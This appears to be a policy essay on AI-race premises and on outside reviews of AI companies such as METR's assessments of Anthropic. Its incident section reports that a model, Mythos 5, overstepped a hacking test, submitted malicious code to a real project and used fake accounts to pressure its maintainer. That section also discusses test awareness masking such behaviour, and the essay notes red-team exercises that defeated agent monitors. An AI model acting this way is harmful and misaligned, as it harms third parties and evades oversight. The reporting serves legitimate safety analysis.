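According to Transformer, three linked ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Some officials in the Trump administration have defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's senior adviser on AI, said it meant that the world runs on American technology rather than China's, a definition that makes the race a competition for market share with no end point.

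The case for AGI arriving suddenly is that AI could do the research that improves AI, creating a feedback loop. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits this loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work. The extra work increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort then produces better AI, which starts the loop again.

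Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If AI's ability takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each later doubling instead takes 25 per cent longer, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, ten take about 33 years. AI would be improving AI in both cases, but the first would look like a finish line and the second like gradual progress.

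There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using a newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR has also estimated that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, mostly because of AI.

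In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Davidson is more cautious. He thinks the new evidence makes early automation of AI research much more likely, but that a lack of computing power could still keep the loop from accelerating. Even then, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

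In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform an economy or an army suddenly. It is a weaker reason to doubt a sudden change inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for trials or customers.

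Their other argument does apply inside the companies. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and research involves many open-ended decisions. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

Other tests support this. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. But they fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The gap may not last,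 because models' test designs have improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in about a year.

The premise that AGI will arrive at a single moment is unsupported for now. AI is speeding up research, but its abilities are arriving at different times, and nobody has yet seen AI improve itself without human direction. The opposite premise is that AI will spread gradually. The evidence supports this, with caveats, for the economy as a whole, but not for AI research.

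### Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

A country that reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage only if its lead in AI research compounded, it turned that lead into economic or military power, and its rival could not copy or steal the technology in time.

A lead could compound because the country with better AI would use it to make further improvements sooner. The objection is that the follower gets the same help a few months later. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its research speeds up two and a half times (the middle of Davidson's range) when AI takes it over. While the follower spends six months reaching that stage, the leader makes as much progress as used to take 15 months, which more than doubles its advantage in ability. The follower then speeds up too, so the leader is still only six months ahead in time.

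The lead, measured in months, would grow only if the leader had something the follower couldn't get. The United States has many more advanced chips than China. If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, as Davidson thinks possible, AI research will accelerate less, but the country with more chips will keep its lead more easily.

The value of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. If AI's ability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable as the follower's. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is only about 1.4 times as capable. A leader would therefore have to use its advantage before progress slowed.

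The first country to build AGI might not overtake its rivals, because it has to put AI to use before it gains power from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. But America's better models have not clearly given it a lead in using AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by CSIS, 56 per cent of organisations in Greater China used AI commercially, compared with 57 per cent in North America. CSIS's analysts think China could become much more productive by building AI into its leading industries, even if its models lag.

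Armies also need time to buy equipment and retrain. China has nuclear weapons, so a rival with far better AI would still have to find a way to disable nearly all of them before it could dictate terms. Hacking is the most likely exception, because it needs no new factories or weapons. It is also the area where American models were furthest ahead in the government tests.

Copying is the final obstacle to a lasting advantage. AI companies believe that some of their knowledge would help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could speed up other developers. This shows that a leader can keep secrets, but also that a stolen document could be useful to a rival. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.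 Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, a much better guarded technology, lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet spies.

A leader could prevent distillation by using its best models only inside the company. It would then earn less from them and spread their benefits more slowly, which would make it harder to turn the lead into economic power.

All three steps have to succeed, so the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the chance of a lasting advantage is about 22 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 51 per cent. However, a brief advantage could become a lasting one if the leader used it to stop its rival from catching up.

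The premise is therefore unsupported. The claim that being first would be worth little is also unsupported, because nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does most of a country's research.

### Whether going faster is safer

Supporters of racing often argue that the leading country can use its lead to make AI safer. A country six months ahead can stop for three months to fix a dangerous model and still be first, but a country level with its rival would fall behind. Faster research might also make AI safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. The company aims to have such a system by March 2028, although it says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

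The argument that a leader can use its lead for safety works only if the leader is willing to slow down. A company that refuses every delay because of China will reach AGI without having used its lead for safety. AI may also speed up safety research less than it speeds up AI development, because judging whether a system is safe is an open-ended task, and AI is weaker at those. The test designs that METR's staff rejected were an example of this weakness.

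In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories chose to take part, so they do not represent everyone in the industry. Still, their request suggests that many people close to the work do not think a company or a country can count on being able to slow down alone when it needs to.

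Amodei's November 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is a more specific plan for using a lead. It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A law would bind every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. Axios reported that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

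The 90-day wait would probably delay research by less than 90 days, because researchers could continue with the older model. If the new model made them 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot, they could do 90 days' worth of the old model's work in 50 days, so the wait would set them back by about 40 days. America's lead of three to eight months is long enough for two to six such delays, even if China did not slow down. METR tested only one task, though, and the delay would be longer if the new model sped up research much more.

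President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Amodei's wait easily meets that condition. On the lowest estimate of the gap, China would at most catch up even if the whole American industry stopped for three months. The condition rules out only a long halt by the United States alone. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, so meeting the condition may not be enough to win his support.

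These proposals show that the United States could accept some delay, but not whether racing or delaying is more dangerous. That depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with an AI catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose racing carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a long delay lowers this to 7 per cent, but the delay raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10 per cent to 40. If a catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm, the delay prevents 3 points of expected harm but adds 30 per cent of the harm a Chinese lead would do. Racing is safer only if a Chinese lead would do more than 10 points of harm, a tenth as much as a catastrophe.

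Someone who expects a Chinese lead to be permanent could reasonably rate its harm above that level, and someone who expects it to last a few months could rate it well below. No public evidence settles either estimate, so the premise is unsupported. The claim that delay is always safer is also unsupported, because a delay might let a less careful developer take the lead.

### The eight premises together

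| Premise | Rating | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders are pursuing AGI as a decisive prize | Unsupported | The contest is less urgent, though Chinese companies could still reach AGI first |
| China is close enough behind that an American delay would hand it the lead | Supported with caveats | The United States can afford longer delays |
| Export controls preserve the American lead | Supported with caveats | Washington could relax the controls without losing much |
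| China would not match American restraint | Unsupported | A limit on both countries becomes possible |
| AGI is near | Supported with caveats | Governments have time to build inspections and negotiate |
| AGI is a point that one side reaches first, not a gradual spread | Unsupported | How well each country uses AI matters more than who builds it first |
| The first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | Unsupported | A delay for safety can be worthwhile even if China takes the lead |
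| Going faster adds less danger than letting the rival lead | Unsupported | Slowing down is the safer policy |

Policy depends most on whether the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage and whether China would match American restraint. The premise about danger largely follows from the others, so it matters less on its own than it seems to. Whether China's leaders want AGI also matters less, because even if they didn't, an American official who believed in a lasting advantage would still worry about DeepSeek.

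We can use the invented numbers above to see what happens if either premise fails. Suppose a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 50 points if it lasts and 5 if it doesn't. Suppose also that if both countries kept to a limit that each could verify, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4 per cent and the chance of a Chinese lead would stay at 10 per cent. The table gives the expected loss from each policy, so lower is better.

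| American policy | If the advantage lasts | If it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 15 | 10.5 |
| Delay alone | 27 | 9 |
| A limit that both countries keep | 9 | 4.5 |

If China will not accept a limit and a Chinese lead would last, the United States should keep racing. If China will not accept a limit but its lead would not last, the United States should delay alone. If China would match American restraint, both countries should accept a limit, whether or not a lead would last.

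Different numbers could change the choice between racing and delaying without China. If the advantage of being first doesn't last, delaying is better only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. An official who expects a smaller reduction should keep racing if China refuses a limit.

The two premises also differ in how soon anyone can test them. Until one country is far ahead, nobody will know whether its advantage will last, and by then it may be too late to choose another policy. The United States could test now whether China would accept a limit, and if China refused, the United States could go on racing, having lost little.

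## Outside reviews and internal dissent at AI companies

AI companies can examine their own version of the race narrative, which is that they must build the most advanced AI because otherwise somebody less careful will. No leading company appears to have published an outside critique of that argument, though companies do let outsiders attack their models and, more recently, their safety systems.

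### What outsiders have tested

METR's list of its publications up to November 2026 includes tests of models before release, reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and two exercises in which METR staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each exercise lasted three weeks and revealed new weaknesses. The list contains no review of a company's reasons for building frontier AI.

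Outsiders could test those reasons. A company that makes this argument assumes that if it held back, a rival would build a comparable system about as soon, that it is more careful than the rival, and that its own work does not speed up everyone else.

Anthropic used a related argument in its August 2026 risk report, which outsiders partly reviewed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also weighs marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds given that other developers exist. Marginal risk depends heavily on what the others would do. In an invented example, five companies together create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If any one stopped, the others would do nearly the same work, and the chance would fall only to 9.5 per cent. Each company could correctly report a marginal risk of half a percentage point, but the five figures would add up to 2.5 points,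 a quarter of the real danger.

If the company that stopped had been setting the pace, the others might slow down too, and that company's marginal risk would be much larger. METR's two published reviews of the August report cover its sections on automated research and on misalignment, so the assumption about other developers has apparently not been reviewed in this way.

### METR's work at Anthropic

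METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published in November 2026, is probably the closest thing to a counter-report at an AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. It could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

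Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's reviewers had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially. They do not seem to have started out alarmed, which makes their conclusion more credible than that of Team B, whose organisers had chosen members for their sombre views.

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of the team agreed with it but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other methods give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have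 been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

Employees' impressions would have been a poor substitute for this work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait days for the computing power to run it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration, though one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

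### The August risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

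METR was right about the wording. If errors in either direction are equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 means the true figure has nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic's belief that it had guessed too high lowers that chance, but does not justify leaving out the possibility. American officials similarly dropped qualifiers from the 2002 estimate on Iraq, although their omissions made the danger look greater and Anthropic's made it look smaller.

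The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

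Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic thus changed its official position within days of an outside challenge, which Israel's Revision Department rarely achieved with AMAN. METR may not have been the only cause. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors in a share sale filing. It had also heard similar criticism in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few people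 and poorly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say publicly when this affected its findings. As a result, most of METR's best evidence is missing, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

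The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported no redactions in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But they had seen only the company's internal report. The November team saw far more, including more that Anthropic wanted to hide.

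Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a form of the race argument. It may be sound, since publishing a faster way to train models could make every developer more dangerous. The redactions also protect the company's profits, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more. People who don't build AI could see the evidence without creating that risk, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

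METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic justifies building frontier AI by saying that it is more careful than its rivals, so it should be able to show how much of its computing power goes to safety. But dropping the check doesn't prove that the figure was embarrassing, because Anthropic may have wanted to keep the breakdown from competitors.

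### Two analyses of the same incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It first described the incident publicly in its *Incident Report* of 4 August, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way.

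This was close to competitive analysis, except that both sides had something to defend, since AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. But Anthropic also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI (2026) accepted that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, and described work to make its own more secure.

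AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

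XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. AISI found that the newer models more often wrote that they were in a test. If awareness is the reason, they might behave worse in ordinary use.

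Test awareness and better training could each explain why a newer model attacks less often than Mythos 5, but they predict different patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 attacks in 20 of 100 runs and the newer model in nine of 100. The newer model mentions a test in 60 of its runs and attacks in one of them. It attacks in eight of the other 40, which is 20 per cent, the same rate as Mythos 5, so awareness would explain the improvement. If it attacked in about 9 per cent of runs whether or not it mentioned a test, better training would be more likely. The comparison is imperfect because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Awareness can also make attacks more likely, since Mythos 5 treated its belief that people were simulated as a reason to attack them.

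AISI and Anthropic published separately on the same day, so readers could see disagreements that the two might have played down in a joint report. An AI company could have an outsider examine its strategy in the same way, with each publishing its own account.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers need employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact between employees and outside reviewers. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute.

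OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

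Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if evidence showed that it also disciplined employees who shared similar information with METR without criticising the company.

The dismissals therefore don't prove that OpenAI punishes disagreement, but they could discourage employees from speaking up even if the company's account is right, because people may not know which conversations are safe. If ten people know of a problem and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 40 per cent. Someone would probably still report a problem that hundreds of people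 can see, but one known only to a small team might go unreported.

Clear permission to share confidential information with investigators would reduce the fear. In its published terms, Anthropic gave its staff that permission for a separate eight-week METR investigation of four earlier incidents, in which misconfigured tests connected Claude to the internet.

The case also complicates the advice to prefer sincere dissenters, whom experiments found more effective than assigned ones. A devil's advocate can say that disagreeing is part of the job. Korbak similarly said that talking to METR was part of his job, but that explanation was not enough.

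### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

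This is good evidence that people at both companies have serious doubts, so a devil's advocate would have somebody to encourage, as one would have had among Kennedy's advisers in 1961. It is weak evidence about how risky it is to disagree. Employees may have talked to journalists because their managers would not listen, or because doubt had become so common that voicing it was no longer risky. An anonymous survey inside each company could distinguish between these explanations and would show whether "many" means a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

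The doubts are mostly about whether to release a model, a narrower question than whether to keep racing. A company could satisfy employees who oppose a release by keeping the model internal, and then use it to build the next one faster. This would also be harder for outsiders to notice. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

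Employees criticised the pace of the whole industry more openly in the July letter. But Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the bosses have signed too, especially one that asks governments to act, and would risk more by telling those bosses that their own company should stop first.

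### What the new auditors could examine

On 3 December 2026, the White House said six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors must check.

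The phrase "internal controls" suggests that auditors will mainly check whether a company has adequate safety procedures and follows them. The table gives a provisional view of how much such checks would accomplish.

| Question | Would an audit of safety controls cover it? | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests its own policy requires? | Almost certainly | Test records |
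| Can AI agents evade the company's monitoring? | Probably | Permission to attack the monitoring system |
| How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | Only if the standards require it | Data on unreleased models |
| How much computing power goes to safety? | Only if the standards require it | Records of computing use |
| Would a rival build the same system as soon if the company waited? | Probably not | The company's evidence about rivals, and experts to assess it |

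METR has shown that an outsider can estimate the speed of research. With figures on research speed and computing power, an auditor could test part of a company's argument for its strategy, such as a claim that it stays at the frontier to make AI safer. The figures would not show what Chinese or American rivals would do during a delay.

The auditors' independence is also uncertain. A company that hires its auditor can replace a critical one with a milder one. METR took no money from Anthropic but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Auditors who also depend on the companies for fees would have a stronger reason to avoid criticising them.

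The January standards could let auditors examine a company's reasons for moving quickly without asking them to decide its strategy. The standards could require a company that rejects a delay because of a rival to record its beliefs about that rival and the evidence for them. An auditor could then check whether the evidence existed, how old it was, and whether anyone inside the company had disputed it.

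## How a challenge to AI race assumptions could be run

If companies recorded their beliefs about rivals, challengers would have something definite to test. But past challengers have often had good material and still changed nothing. The table compares eight of the earlier cases.

| Case | Who chose the challengers | Did they hold the view they argued? | Evidence they saw | Readers | Could readers ignore them? | Effect |
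|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision Department on Lebanon, 1998–2000 | AMAN | Yes | AMAN's intelligence | AMAN's leaders, prime minister's office | Yes | AMAN kept its view; the papers may have encouraged Barak |
| Revision Department on Hamas, September 2023 | AMAN | Apparently | AMAN's intelligence, in principle | Military and political leaders | In practice, yes | None known |
| CIA devil's advocate trials, 1974 | Colby's staff | No, they were assigned | The analysts' papers | Analysts | Yes | No permanent post |
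| Team B on Soviet aims, 1976 | The CIA, largely on Pipes's advice | Yes | The same as Team A | The agencies and, after leaks, the public | The agencies could | Small on the estimate, larger on public debate |
| B team on missile accuracy, 1976 | The CIA | Unclear | The same as Team A | CIA analysts | Less easily, because they met and argued | A new estimate, further from the truth |
| Red Cell on Iraq, 2002–03 | The CIA | No, they speculated | Secret intelligence | Senior officials | Yes | None on the weapons estimate, which they did not question |
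| Reviews of the bin Laden evidence, 2011 | Intelligence officials | Yes | The same as the original analysts | The president | Not easily | Lower confidence, same decision |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR, with Anthropic's consent | Yes, after studying the data | Internal data, with gaps | The company and the public | Not easily, once METR published | Anthropic changed its official position within days |

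Colonel Even and the department's head in 2023 apparently believed what they wrote, but AMAN rejected both, so being sincere did not guarantee a challenger influence. Nearly all the challengers had some access to secret evidence, so that did not guarantee influence either.

The most effective challengers either answered a quantitative question or reached the decision-maker before the decision was made. METR also had the advantage of publishing while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

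Challengers were most often ignored when they didn't ask anyone to do anything specific and nobody had to reply. Team B was captured because its organisers recruited from one side and gave it a question with no agreed way to test the answer. The B team on missile accuracy was influential but wrong, so somebody should later check the challengers' forecasts as well as the leaders'. Eight well-documented cases are too few to show which of these features matters most.

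### Two designs

The numbers of people, pages and days in this table are suggestions. No experiment has tested them.

| | For the American government | For an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official defends a costly or hard-to-reverse AI policy by saying that China would otherwise win | An executive rejects a delay or a safeguard because a rival would not wait |
| Members | Three supporters of the race narrative, three critics, three China specialists | Two employees who support the company's pace, two who would slow down, a China specialist, an outside tester of AI models and an outside chair |
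| Evidence | The classified file, including who supplied each report | Data on computing power, unreleased models and rivals |
| Product | Ratings of the narrative's eight premises in 15 pages, with each member's probabilities | A ten-page counter-report on what rivals would do during a delay |
| Written reply | From the official, within 30 days | From the chief executive to the board, within 14 days |
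| Forecasts | 15 questions, due in 6 to 24 months | 10 questions, due in 3 to 12 months |
| Length | Six weeks | Three weeks |

### The government exercise

Officials should not be able to block a challenge to their own policy. The race narrative would easily have met General Wilson's three conditions from 1975, but under his compromise George Carver would still have decided whether to appoint a devil's advocate. In this design, the director of national intelligence would start the exercise, and the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee could jointly require one.

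Those two senators could also approve the first supporter and the first critic, who would each choose two colleagues. The six would then agree on the China specialists, who should all read Chinese. At least one should know the Communist Party's politics, and another should know the country's AI developers. Nobody needs to play devil's advocate, because plenty of qualified people sincerely hold each view. Before the first meeting, every member would privately write down a probability for each premise. These estimates would show how far the members disagree and, later, who changed their mind.

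Members need to know who supplied each report so that they can tell whether ten warnings of a Chinese AGI project come from ten sources or from one. The official who replies may reject every point but must give the evidence for doing so. The Research Division of AMAN, Israeli military intelligence, ignored a similar duty in 2010, so any failure to reply should be reported automatically to the Senate committee.

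The official, the supporters and the critics would all answer the same forecasting questions, such as whether Beijing will publish a plan with a date for AGI. Someone who took no part in the exercise should score the answers.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, could host the challenge. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other named members are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Because the task force reports to the president, it could put a challenge in front of him quickly, and it already plans to consult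 AI companies and public interest groups.

But its job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It can still ask whether the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, because a country may want to lead for ordinary commercial reasons. Its members would find it awkward, though, to report that the race matters less than its founder thinks. Also, none of the named members holds a post that is mainly about China.

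Clayton's other office is a better place to run the challenge, because the law already makes the director of national intelligence responsible for alternative analysis. The National Intelligence Council, which works for the director, also brings together analysts from different agencies to write joint estimates. The task force could receive the report and be required to reply. The Senate committee, which investigated the Team B exercise, could keep the forecasts and publish the scores. A new office shared by all the agencies would be riskier. Israel tried to create one for its whole intelligence community, and INSS describes the attempt as a failure.

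### The company exercise

The two employees who favor slowing down should be volunteers who expressed that view before anyone asked them to join. An anonymous survey could first show how many of their colleagues agree. Given the dismissals at OpenAI, the volunteers would need written permission to share confidential material with the other members, and a promise that an outsider would review any later disciplinary case against them.

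The board's independent directors could host the exercise and appoint the chair. METR or one of the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could supply the outside tester. An auditor with several clients could also check what they say about one another. If one company says that an American competitor would release a similar model within two months, an auditor that also works for the competitor could compare the claim with the competitor's real schedule. Even reporting that the claim looks wrong would reveal something about that schedule, so the companies would have to agree to the check in advance, with advice on competition law. The method would not work for Chinese rivals, so the exercise still needs a China specialist.

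Forecasts can test a company's argument even if the company never delays anything. Suppose the company puts an 80 per cent chance on a Chinese developer matching its new model within six months, and the challengers say 30 per cent. If none matches it in that time, the result is 3.5 times as likely on the challengers' view as on the company's (70 per cent against 20). Someone who had trusted both equally should then give the challengers' view a 78 per cent chance of being the better one. A second such result on an independent question would raise this to about 92 per cent. Questions about the same rival are not fully independent, so the board would learn less from ten of them than the arithmetic suggests.

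### Secrecy, capture, ritual and delay

Officials may object that the best evidence about China is secret. Members could rate the premises from public evidence, then rate them again after reading the classified evidence. The government could publish both sets of ratings without the reasons for any change, though it might have to withhold a changed rating that would reveal a source. If the ratings barely moved, officials could no longer imply that secret intelligence settles the matter. Outsiders can wait months for security clearance, so the host should keep a list of cleared people from both camps.

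Appointing equal numbers of supporters and critics would prevent one side from dominating the panel, as happened with Team B, but it could make a question look evenly balanced when the evidence favors one side. Publishing each member's probability estimates would reduce this problem. If two of the three supporters end up doubting that AGI brings a lasting advantage, readers will learn more from that than from a five-to-four vote.

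An official could also run the exercise for appearances, telling Congress that experts had tested the policy when no finding could have changed it. To make this harder, the official should write down beforehand which findings would change the policy. If the official can't name any, the host should cancel the exercise and tell the Senate committee why. Officials might name only findings that nobody expects, so the members should estimate how likely each one is before they start. A company's chief executive should do the same for the board. A determined official or executive could still misuse the exercise, but there would be a written record.

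If the race is real, delay is a serious objection to the exercise. China is probably three to eight months behind, and halting all American development for six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The exercise therefore should not stop anyone's work. It takes nine people six weeks, or about one person-year, and researchers can keep training models in the meantime. Most government decisions about chips or treaties can wait six weeks. If one can't, the official should act first and still reply to the challenge afterwards, since many policies can be changed later. A company that has only days to decide about a dangerous model should decide on safety grounds and examine its rivals afterwards.

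### Language models in the critic's role

A language model could do some of this work in hours. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a model as a facilitator in a study of 138 online groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, using facts split among its members. In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or, when the group seemed to agree too quickly, argue for another candidate. It sent a message only when it scored the likely benefit above 70 out of 100, and it was not told which candidate was best.

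The share of groups that chose correctly was 32.6 per cent without the model and 56.5 per cent with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups that shared one facilitator also mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

The experiment does not show that the devil's advocacy helped, because the researchers never tested it without the summaries and prompts. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from winning over a last doubter. Each member's facts also pointed to a different candidate, so one person in every group had reason to favour the right one from the start. AMAN's problem in 2023 was harder because it had too much agreement and few senior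 doubters.

AI models might help junior dissenters. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said that a model playing devil's advocate made it feel as if "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision was the same. V. and the border sentries might have welcomed such support, but it would not have led anyone to move troops.

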